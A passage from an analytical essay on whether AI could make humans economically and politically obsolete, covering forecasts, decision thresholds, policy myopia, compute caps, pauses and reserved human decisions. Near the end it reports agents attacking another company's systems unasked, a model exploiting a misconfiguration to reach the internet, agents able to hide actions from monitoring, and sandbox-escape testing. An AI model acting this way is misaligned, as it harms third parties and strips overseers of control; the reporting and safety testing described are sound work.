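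It is unclear how much competition would constrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which MacInnes and co-authors argue that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. Duvenaud describes a reply that uses game theory to show that two rival powers could reach a stable balance in which both still spend a lot on welfare.

### Rule by a few people and rule by nobody

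People who worry about losing control of government often treat two different outcomes as one. A few people who own the AI could hold all the power, or so many decisions could pass to AI systems that no person held power.

Carvalho focuses on rule by a few, which he presents as a worst case, not a forecast. He imagines AI companies merging with the security services and absorbing much of the economy. The companies' owners would no longer need workers and might withdraw from society altogether. For example, a family that owned a car factory could convert it to build robots to farm its land and run its household. The family would then sell nothing and buy very little, so the state would have few transactions to tax.

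Kulveit and colleagues focus more on power passing to AI systems. Competition pushes companies to delegate more to AI than they can check, and ministries face similar pressure from rival states. The companies' owners might still be rich on paper, but they would neither make nor understand the decisions that determined what the economy produced. Eventually, most economic activity could serve purposes that no person had chosen.

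A policy that keeps a few people from taking power may not keep humans from losing control to AI, or vice versa. Giving every citizen shares in AI companies would make rule by a few owners less likely. But ten million shareholders who told their AI managers to seek the highest return could lose control just as ten would. A powerful world authority might restrain the competition that leads everyone to delegate to AI, but whoever ran it could become the ruling few. Duvenaud thinks stable good outcomes probably need strong global coordination, and he finds this very scary.

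Either outcome could also lead to the other. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a slow loss of public control over the army and the ministries, followed by a sudden seizure of power. But a small ruling group could also hand its decisions to AI one at a time until it ruled in name only. Duvenaud cares less about who is at the top than about whether the state needs its citizens. A human dictator who didn't need them would worry him more than a machine government that did. His test may be the right one for judging how badly a government could treat people, but it is easier to organise resistance to a dictator than to thousands of separate decisions to delegate, each of which seemed sensible when it was made.

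### Whether citizens could keep their influence

Laws often protect the property and votes of people whom the economy doesn't need, such as pensioners. But workers have their own reasons to favor pensions, because they expect to grow old and would otherwise have to support their parents themselves. Owners of AI companies would have no such reasons to support everyone else. However, people without work would make up most of the electorate and could vote to protect themselves.

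Duvenaud answers people who trust in property and law with the history of aristocrats and kings. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth it created. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. The monarchy once formally had absolute power, but Parliament and the press gradually took over the real decisions, and the king became a figurehead.

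These examples show that people can own the old sources of wealth, or hold the highest office, and still lose control of what comes next. They give less reason to fear for people's survival, because the law went on protecting the aristocrats' estates and the royal family still lives in palaces. The history is therefore better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute. But the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats wanted secure property rights for themselves, and it isn't clear that institutions run by AI would need the same rights for people. Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive argument that people would lose even a small, permanent income from the machines. He worries instead that they would be like a useless head of state, presiding over an economy they didn't understand.

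AI could also strengthen citizens. An AI loyal to its user could explain what a bill would do, warn her that she was losing influence and help her organise with others. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he has two doubts. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate, as they did before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let the public have fully loyal AI. They have good reason to stop AI from helping terrorists, but they could extend the same restrictions to people planning a disruptive protest, while officials kept the unrestricted version.

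Voters could act before they lost their leverage. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, doubts that Britain would turn authoritarian simply because its people stopped working. He argues that they would still value democracy and would have substantial wealth and plenty of time to defend it. Duvenaud thinks this free time could itself provoke a crackdown. If people's income came from the state, he expects that many would campaign full-time for a larger share and that governments would find the unrest intolerable. But a government that tried to suppress its citizens while it still relied on human soldiers and workers could well fail.

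So a great deal depends on whether people secure their rights while the state still needs them. Norway had its institutions in place before the oil money arrived. Duvenaud agrees that early coordination could prevent the worst outcomes, but he expects the first years to look good to the average person, with better services at much lower prices. Voters would then have little reason to demand new protections when they had the most power to get them.

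## Whether ignoring the prospect is a policy failure

If voters see little reason to demand new protections while they still have the power to win them, a government that waits for public pressure may act too late. Some writers conclude that governments are already failing their citizens by ignoring human obsolescence. Their argument has five premises:

1. Obsolescence is likely enough to matter.
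2. Preparing for it takes years.
3. People lose bargaining power as employers and the state need them less.
4. People could never recover some of what they lost.
5. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it has consequences.

None of this requires obsolescence to be certain, or even more likely than not. Planners in a river town build flood defences without knowing whether a flood will come this decade. But they need to know roughly how often the river floods, what a wall would cost and whether they could still build one in time once the water started rising.

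### Who makes the argument

David Duvenaud comes closest to defending the whole argument. In *Will AI make us obsolete?* (2025), he writes that obsolescence is "what happens by default" if AI and robotics keep improving. On 80,000 Hours, he imagines a time when the resources that support one "legacy human" could instead run millions of more sympathetic virtual beings, and keeping people around starts to look irresponsible. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises his remedies as tracking AI's influence, regulating it, helping people to organise, and learning how to steer civilisation. Nobody yet has a policy for the last of these, though governments do know how to regulate products and protect trade unions.

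Others defend parts of the argument. In *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024), Growiec calls for better regulation, preferably worldwide, and more public money for AI safety research. Danaher has doubts about general obsolescence, but his emphasis on society's adaptability also gives a reason to prepare.

The EU's AI Act offers some evidence that preparation takes years. It took more than three years to pass, according to *The closing window for AI governance* by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The think tank also cites estimates that the computing power used to train AI grows four- to fivefold each year while algorithms become about three times as efficient. At those rates, the effective computing behind a leading model would grow 1,700- to 3,400-fold in three years. The technology could easily become very different while legislators are working on a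 law, even though that growth wouldn't make a model thousands of times more useful.

The idea that delay could be fatal is much older than AI. In 1863 Samuel Butler urged readers of a New Zealand newspaper to destroy every machine at once, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude to machines had begun. I. J. Good despaired of anyone acting in time. He wrote of himself in the third person, "He thinks we are lemmings," in an autobiographical fragment quoted in the New Statesman (2023).

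### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI could do most human work, partly because they answer different questions. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should have been similar, but they were almost 70 years apart.

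The table compares those answers with later forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and from the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
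| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass several tests, including a maths exam and an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |

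The institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which its median expert considered 80% likely. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute has also warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, described a much faster path in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Several contributors expected the real process to take longer. The Centre for Future Generations recommends using such scenarios to find weaknesses in current policy, and a scenario can do this even if it never comes true.

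The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust forecasts of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that forecasters need questions with clear answers, so they tend to choose narrow skills such as passing exams. Metaculus users gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question was about exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A machine that passes them may still be unable to replace a physicist. Even the institute's more demanding definition only describes what AI could do, whereas obsolescence also depends on whether employers and governments use it.

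The Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026), a commentary by David Timis, cites another Forecasting Research Institute result, which put the chance of "extremely rapid acceleration" at 14%. Timis observes that nobody would board an aircraft with a 14% chance of crashing. His comparison treats rapid progress as a disaster, although it could also bring new medicines and cheaper goods. He is more convincing when he argues that governments should plan for unlikely but damaging outcomes as well as the most likely one.

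### A decision example

Suppose that obsolescence would cost a society 100, in whatever units it uses to measure lost income, security and influence. Preparing now costs 1 and averts half of that loss. Waiting costs nothing and averts a tenth, because the government can still improvise later. If p is the probability of obsolescence, the expected costs are:

Prepare: 1 + 50p

Wait: 90p

Preparing is cheaper if 40p is greater than 1, which means that p only has to exceed 2.5%.

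Now suppose that preparing would do damage costing a further 10 if obsolescence never came. For example, the government might have taxed useful machines or driven researchers abroad. The expected cost of preparing becomes 1 + 50p + 10(1 − p), and p has to exceed 22%. At a probability of 14%, this change reverses the decision:

| Expected cost when p = 14% | Prepare | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing wrongly does no further damage | 8.0 | 12.6 |
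| Preparing wrongly costs a further 10 | 16.6 | 12.6 |

Two ministers could therefore agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do. Suppose both accept a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance that AGI would make people obsolete. Their p would be 20%, eight times the lower threshold but just short of the higher one. The dispute then depends on how much would be lost by preparing for something that never happened, which varies greatly between policies. A survey of how companies use AI would waste a little money, while a ban on training larger models could delay medical discoveries for years.

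The result also depends on how much of the loss a government could still avert if it waited. If it could avert 40% instead of 10%, the two thresholds would rise to 10% and 55%. The claim about bargaining power matters so much because, if people lost the leverage to demand protection before they noticed they needed it, a government that waited would avert very little and the thresholds would stay low.

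Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of making policy. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Policymakers can't measure the costs either, and in their view a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right.

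This is a good reason to distrust a precise answer. But a minister can judge whether the probability is above 2.5% without knowing it precisely, and a government that does nothing is also judging the odds, even if nobody writes the judgement down. The objection is much stronger against expensive or coercive policies. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do little damage if obsolescence never came, so their advice agrees with the calculation more than they suggest.

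### How much risk is worth taking

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, attempt a much larger calculation of this kind. They imagine a planner who acts for humanity and chooses between two futures. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the important decisions and consumption grows much faster, by 30% a year in their main example. But there is a probability p that the AI has the wrong goals and everyone dies at once. If W₀ is total wellbeing in the slow future and W₁ is total wellbeing in the fast one when all goes well, the planner takes the gamble if:

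(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner would accept a risk of up to about 45%. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling, the planner would refuse any risk above roughly 1 in 100,000. Growiec and Prettner consider the ceiling more realistic.

The formula with a ceiling on wellbeing sets it at 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive. The published results are consistent with a starting C of about 47,000. At that level, people today already have more than 99.99% of the maximum wellbeing, so faster growth offers them almost nothing in return for any risk. If people consumed 50 times the minimum, which sounds more plausible, the same formulas would give an acceptable risk of about 1%, still far below many estimates of the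 danger but roughly a thousand times higher than the figure in the paper.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much consumption it would be worth giving up for safety. Even without a ceiling on wellbeing, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption in the fast future grows by 30% a year, so giving up seven-eighths of it would set people back by only about seven years. This is an estimate of what certain safety would be worth, and it doesn't show that anyone knows how to achieve it.

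Neither result applies directly to obsolescence, because people would survive and might be rich. Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as a form of "doom", but their calculation gives doom a value of zero. If obsolescence destroyed half of people's wellbeing instead, the planner without a ceiling would accept a risk of about 91%. If it destroyed less than 45%, the planner would choose fast growth even if obsolescence were certain. The calculation's answer therefore depends on a judgement about how bad it would be to live comfortably with no influence.

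In his 2024 paper, Growiec considers whether concern about such risks amounts to "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. This objection is stronger against refusing a risk of 1 in 100,000 than against the decision example, where even the lower threshold is 1 in 40.

### Policy myopia

Governments might fail to prepare even when preparing is cheap. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo explains this through three mechanisms:

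- Salience capture: AI systems that choose news to hold people's attention make sudden crises look more urgent than slow problems, and governments respond accordingly.
- Capacity cascade: Emergencies take money and staff from long-term work until the government has few people left who could foresee a slow problem or challenge an AI's advice.
- Value lock-in: AI systems go on pursuing the values that people gave them at the start, even after most people's values have changed.

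Each mechanism makes the others worse. For example, a ministry that has lost its experts will delegate more, and its remaining staff will then get less practice. Sahoo simulates this with an equation for C, the capacity of people in government to challenge and change what an AI recommends:

Next year's C = this year's C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09)

D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and the 0.09 applies only in years when people don't use their capacity. In his simulation, government passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Standard remedies, such as formal channels for contesting an AI's decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years, although a chart in the same paper shows it happening at about 25 years with remedies. Without remedies, varying the rate of loss gives a range of 8 to 50 years.

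The simulation can't show that decline is inevitable, because its equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only fall or stay the same. If ministries delegated everything but rebuilt a tenth of their missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 37% of its original level instead of falling towards zero. That would be enough only if the point of no return were below that level.

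Sahoo also offers historical evidence. By his classification, US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the financial crisis ended. This is consistent with a capacity cascade, but budgets change for many reasons, and AI was not allocating federal money in those years. He reports that prevention fell from about 86% of all federal spending to 52%, which can't be right, because the government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. The percentages may refer only to the two kinds of spending he compares.

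He acknowledges that his evidence comes from one country and that his parameters are uncertain. His most useful contribution may be a list of things to measure, such as how often officials challenge an AI's recommendations and how long experts stay in prevention jobs. A government could start collecting those figures now, and they could prove him wrong.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that obsolescence is coming soon enough to plan for. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations learn to use it. Even if AI speeds up invention, the later steps may stay slow.

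Electrification is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came only after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and organised workers. AI seemed to be following a similar course when they wrote. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

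They expect even slower change where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The developers had let it use information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which it would not have when it was most needed. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies couldn't safely let them learn by crashing.

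Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay useful. They think that as AI takes over more tasks, more jobs will consist of specifying what it should do and checking that it does so. They don't expect AI to be much more capable than people using AI, except in a few areas such as chess. For instance, they predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections.

They therefore favor resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with shocks whatever their cause, and oppose nonproliferation, which would limit who can have powerful AI. If only a few companies had it, one leaked model or hidden flaw could affect everyone, and those companies would gain power over everyone else. Obedient AI controlled by a few companies worries them more than a rebellious superintelligence does. So they support open models, but they admit that if they are wrong, open models would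 make a superintelligence harder to contain.

One reply is that AI may spread fastest where it matters most for the goals of technological progress. An AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that better methods don't change society until people deploy them. But using AI to choose what to research next is itself a form of deployment, and that choice could pass to AI inside a few laboratories while most offices had barely changed.

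Their confidence in human control is also open to doubt. They expect market forces to preserve it, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Yet they accept that people who must approve every decision tend either to approve without checking or to lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer audits and automatic monitoring, but people could come to rely on AI for those too. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so it doesn't address the fear that governments will stop needing soldiers.

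Slow diffusion would make waiting less dangerous, since governments could watch what happened and respond, but it would not make obsolescence impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the world they describe, and they compare predicting it to foreseeing computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

### Acting too early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes early action difficult. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. A city could have limited cars cheaply in 1910, but few people then could have foreseen suburbs where people need a car to get around.

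The AI Act shows the risk of acting early. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Centre for Future Generations, which wants faster action, still worries that the law was premature and could commit Europe to an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops.

Collingridge's dilemma is as much an argument against waiting as against acting early. Collingridge himself preferred decisions that people could easily correct if they proved wrong. That preference rules out some preparations, but it favours gathering information and keeping human alternatives available. A government could also pass a rule that would take effect only if a stated measurement crossed a threshold.

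### Present harms and past alarms

Preparing for obsolescence could distract governments from people AI is already harming. Narayanan and Kapoor list discrimination, worse working conditions, surveillance and growing inequality among the problems that deserve more attention. Growiec asks whether spending on future risks is fair to people who are poor now.

There is some evidence that people can worry about AI's long-term risks and its immediate harms at the same time. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks from AI made participants more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Ministers still have to choose what to fund, since money and officials' time are limited, but some policies address both concerns. For example, stronger unions could challenge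 unfair algorithms now and defend workers' influence later.

The record of past predictions is a more serious problem. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned the head of the American car workers' union that automatic factories would bring disastrous unemployment. In 1964 a group of academics and activists told President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income. A presidential commission concluded in 1966 that technology eliminates jobs but not work. American unemployment fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969.

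Those alarms proved wrong because machines still left plenty of work that only people could do, like the labourer's pipe fitting. Their failure is good evidence against the claim that fast automation must cause mass unemployment. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if machines could do everything, since no economy has been in that position. It is still reasonable to ask people who raise the alarm again which tasks they think machines will take over, and when.

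The 1966 commission also recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who couldn't find work. Although the predicted crisis never came, both policies could have helped people who were poor for other reasons, so preparing for it would not necessarily have been wasted effort.

### What governments have planned

Official plans from 2025 and 2026 show that governments have thought about AI's effects on work. In the United States, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mainly about winning a technological race, and it describes AI as a complement to American workers, not a replacement. But it proposes a research hub in the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on jobs and plan for different levels of impact. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI.

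Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that officials had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 when the EU negotiated its current budget, and now expected it in 2026. The Centre for Future Generations quotes her remarks in its work on labour shocks. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and its accompanying code of practice directs developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of losing control of them. Job losses and the concentration of power largely fall outside the act.

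The think tank interface's summary of the Politico article *The AI doom list is long. The political answers are still short* describes EU policymakers as focused on competitiveness and deregulation, and says Brussels still leaves most labour policy to national governments. The European Policy Centre's *AI's impact on Europe's job market* says "very little is being done to prepare" for a large rise in unemployment. It calls the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments will take years to negotiate, an opportunity. The centre is a think tank that wants more action, but its complaint is specific enough to check against the final budget.

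Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 focuses on computing power and faster adoption. A year later the government announced a unit to study AI and the future of work. It also published the International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries. That report comes closer to the subject of obsolescence. Its 2025 edition describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI and stop overseeing it, either because the decisions are too complex or because they trust the system too much.

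China's State Council set a target in August 2025 for AI agents and devices to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030. The same "AI Plus" policy calls for officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards areas that create jobs. As written, this goes further than the American or British plans, because it is meant to influence which technologies people develop as well as how workers adapt to them. It is much less clear how officials will choose between creating jobs and meeting the adoption target when the two conflict.

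Governments have therefore not ignored job losses or the danger of uncontrollable AI, but none of these plans covers how citizens would keep their influence if the economy and the army could run without them. A small public research team could start studying that question cheaply, and its work would fit the evidence-gathering that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Even a government that expects AI to be a normal technology has little excuse for not funding such a team. Refusing expensive restrictions is much harder to call negligent while estimates of the risk, and of the consequences of being wrong, differ so widely.

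## Keeping people necessary through limits on AI and reserved roles

Restrictions on AI are the most expensive way to prepare for human obsolescence, but they could prevent it, while other policies would only soften it. A government can ban companies from building AI that could completely replace a person. Or it can allow such AI but reserve certain decisions for people by law.

### Aguirre's case for closing the gates

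Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, wants governments to stop AI development short of AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes AGI as a combination of three properties: autonomy (it can carry out long tasks without supervision), generality (it can work in many fields) and intelligence (it has expert-level skill). Many useful systems lack at least one of these. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes very well but does nothing else. GPT-4 could discuss almost anything, but a person had to prompt it at each step.

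Aguirre argues that people are so effective because they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A company that buys a narrow system still needs someone to decide when to use it, and a company that buys a passive one needs someone to act on its answers. Full AGI would leave no such gap for people to fill, and Aguirre thinks that people could not control it. AI companies hope that each generation of AI will help align the next, so that it wants what people want. Aguirre compares this to a fern that persuades a six-year-old to look after it. The child writes instructions for an older child, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. He doubts that General Motors would then do what the fern wanted.

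His plan starts with caps on computing, measured in single calculations called floating-point operations. No company could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model or run a system at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. When he wrote, no existing system had used as many as 10²⁷ operations in training. He roughly estimates that running at the maximum speed would take about 100,000 of the AI chips common in 2025. Companies would have to report anything above a hundredth of either cap. According to an appendix, *Compute accounting technical details*, the total for a small model would include the computing behind any larger model that helped to train it, so a company couldn't get around the cap by training in stages.

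The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre admits that they would probably not prevent an AGI powerful enough to upend society unless they were very low, so he would also use liability to discourage developers from combining the three properties. Someone who is hurt by a product often has to show that its maker was careless. Developers of AI with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, however careful they had been, as companies that transport explosives already do. A victim could claim the full amount from any company involved, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe, or that it used less than a tenth of the computing the caps allow.

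Licensing would follow, though Aguirre expects it to take longer. Developers could freely train a system that was strong in one of the three properties, but would have to register one that was strong in two. A system strong in all three would need government approval before training. Before release, its developer would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level and that nobody could remove the off switch.

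Governments could enforce the caps through the chips, because very few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Each chip would contain a secret key and need regular permission to keep working, much as Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely. Inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres, since the signal has to travel there and back. Several governments could share control so that none could grant permission alone. Aguirre suggests that the United States start by asking companies to halt any training run above the cap, then negotiate a treaty with China and the other countries that make advanced chips.

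In place of AGI he would build "Tool AI", such as research tools for scientists, advisers that answer questions but can't act, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. Such tools can be very powerful without much computing. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

The caps would be hard to maintain. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to reach a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year, and he concedes that a cap would not be useful for long if the most capable AI followed the same trend. At that rate, developers five years from now would need only 10²⁵ operations to do what takes 10²⁷ today. To have the same effect, the cap would have to fall to the level at which his plan now requires only a report.

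He also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. By his definitions, AI agents that can do several days of research work arguably have all three properties already. Closing the gates, which in 2025 meant not building such systems, would now probably mean taking away or licensing systems that companies use every day.

### Pauses and permanent limits

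The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. It lists "human economic obsolescence" among its concerns. By July 2026, more than 71,000 people had signed it, ranging from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that any reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development over the next few years, because it would forbid only steps with a substantial chance of leading directly to superintelligence.

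More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if it ever became necessary.

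Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued that companies should already be slowing down, because AI was speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He proposed that every leading company admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because models were too simple for safety researchers to learn much from them. He now thinks that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

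In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Among other rules, he wants the law to make companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days and reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

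| Proposal | What it would restrict | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Training and running AI above the computing caps | When countries agree to raise the caps |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | Not applicable |
| Amodei | Using a new frontier model to improve the next one | After 60 to 90 days, unless a regulator extends it |
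| Casar and Sanders | Developing superintelligence | Never |

Amodei's waiting period would make little difference while a new generation of models takes many months to build, but it would matter much more if AI could build its successors in days. With a 90-day wait, a company could build at most about four generations a year. Anthropic is now trying out a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 a year.

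A pause keeps people necessary only while it lasts, so its value depends on what people do with the time. Even a permanent limit on training would leave companies free to replace workers with the AI they already have. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models the size of GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of growth without anyone training a larger one. Aguirre expects "huge labor displacement" over a period of years even if governments accept his plan.

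Some critics fear the regulator more than the AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Aguirre's shared control over chips would partly address this objection, since no single government could grant permission alone. It would offer less protection to citizens whose own government uses its licensing powers against its critics.

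### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

The companies' own pauses in 2026 were short and partial. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some training of its most powerful models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then, while smaller runs continued so that the company could test new safeguards. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей* reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the models it monitors.

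OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, this pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and the company's internal use of its frontier models. Before the pause ended on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had since repaired its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

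Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues, that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Six METR researchers have also worked inside Anthropic since mid-October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* observes that the company has nevertheless kept announcing more and more powerful models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators have less than the "employee-like" access Amodei promised, because the laboratories have trade secrets to protect.

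These pauses show that a company can stop some of its work quickly when it wants to. They did nothing to keep people necessary, because customers could still use the existing models during the pauses.

### Decisions reserved for people

A law can also keep people necessary in particular jobs, whatever AI can do. In September 2026, California passed a law on employers who let AI alone decide whom to fire. How much such a law protects workers depends on what it counts as a human decision.

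If the law requires only a human signature, a company can send a manager a list of 200 workers chosen by an AI, and she can approve them all in a few minutes. The AI then has the real authority, and hers is only formal. If the law also requires that she be able to decide otherwise, she needs each worker's record, time to read it, the skill to judge it, the power to overrule the AI and no fear of punishment for using that power. At an hour a case, the list would take her five working weeks. Employers will resist this requirement because of the cost, but to meet it they would have to employ more people to make decisions.

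A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025 was closer to the stronger version. If an employer relied mainly on AI to dismiss someone, the bill would have required a human reviewer to look at other evidence, such as personnel files or the person's work. European data protection law already limits important decisions based solely on automated processing. Under regulators' guidance, a human's involvement counts only if that person has the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as the decision if lenders draw heavily on it.

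Even a strong rule could become a formality. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI repeatedly gives good advice, and asks when her role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". If the AI is right more often than she is, overruling it will usually make things worse, and her shareholders will ask why she did it.

Regulators could at least test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports slip images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice, and a labour inspector could similarly add unjustified dismissals to a manager's list. Reviewers would also need to decide some cases without AI, or they might lose their skill, as the Polish endoscopists seem to have done. But passing the test wouldn't make a reviewer better than the AI. The most durable reason to reserve a decision for humans is that people want another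 person to answer for it, and an AI can't fill that role.

### Workers as the force behind limits

Limits on AI need political support, and warnings about superintelligence may not win enough of it. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that workers' movements are the most promising source. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch, that a huge one may come too late, and that a dangerous AI might behave well until it is too powerful to stop. Mass job losses are harder to dismiss and would affect people who take no interest in AI safety. Unions also already know how to organise across borders.

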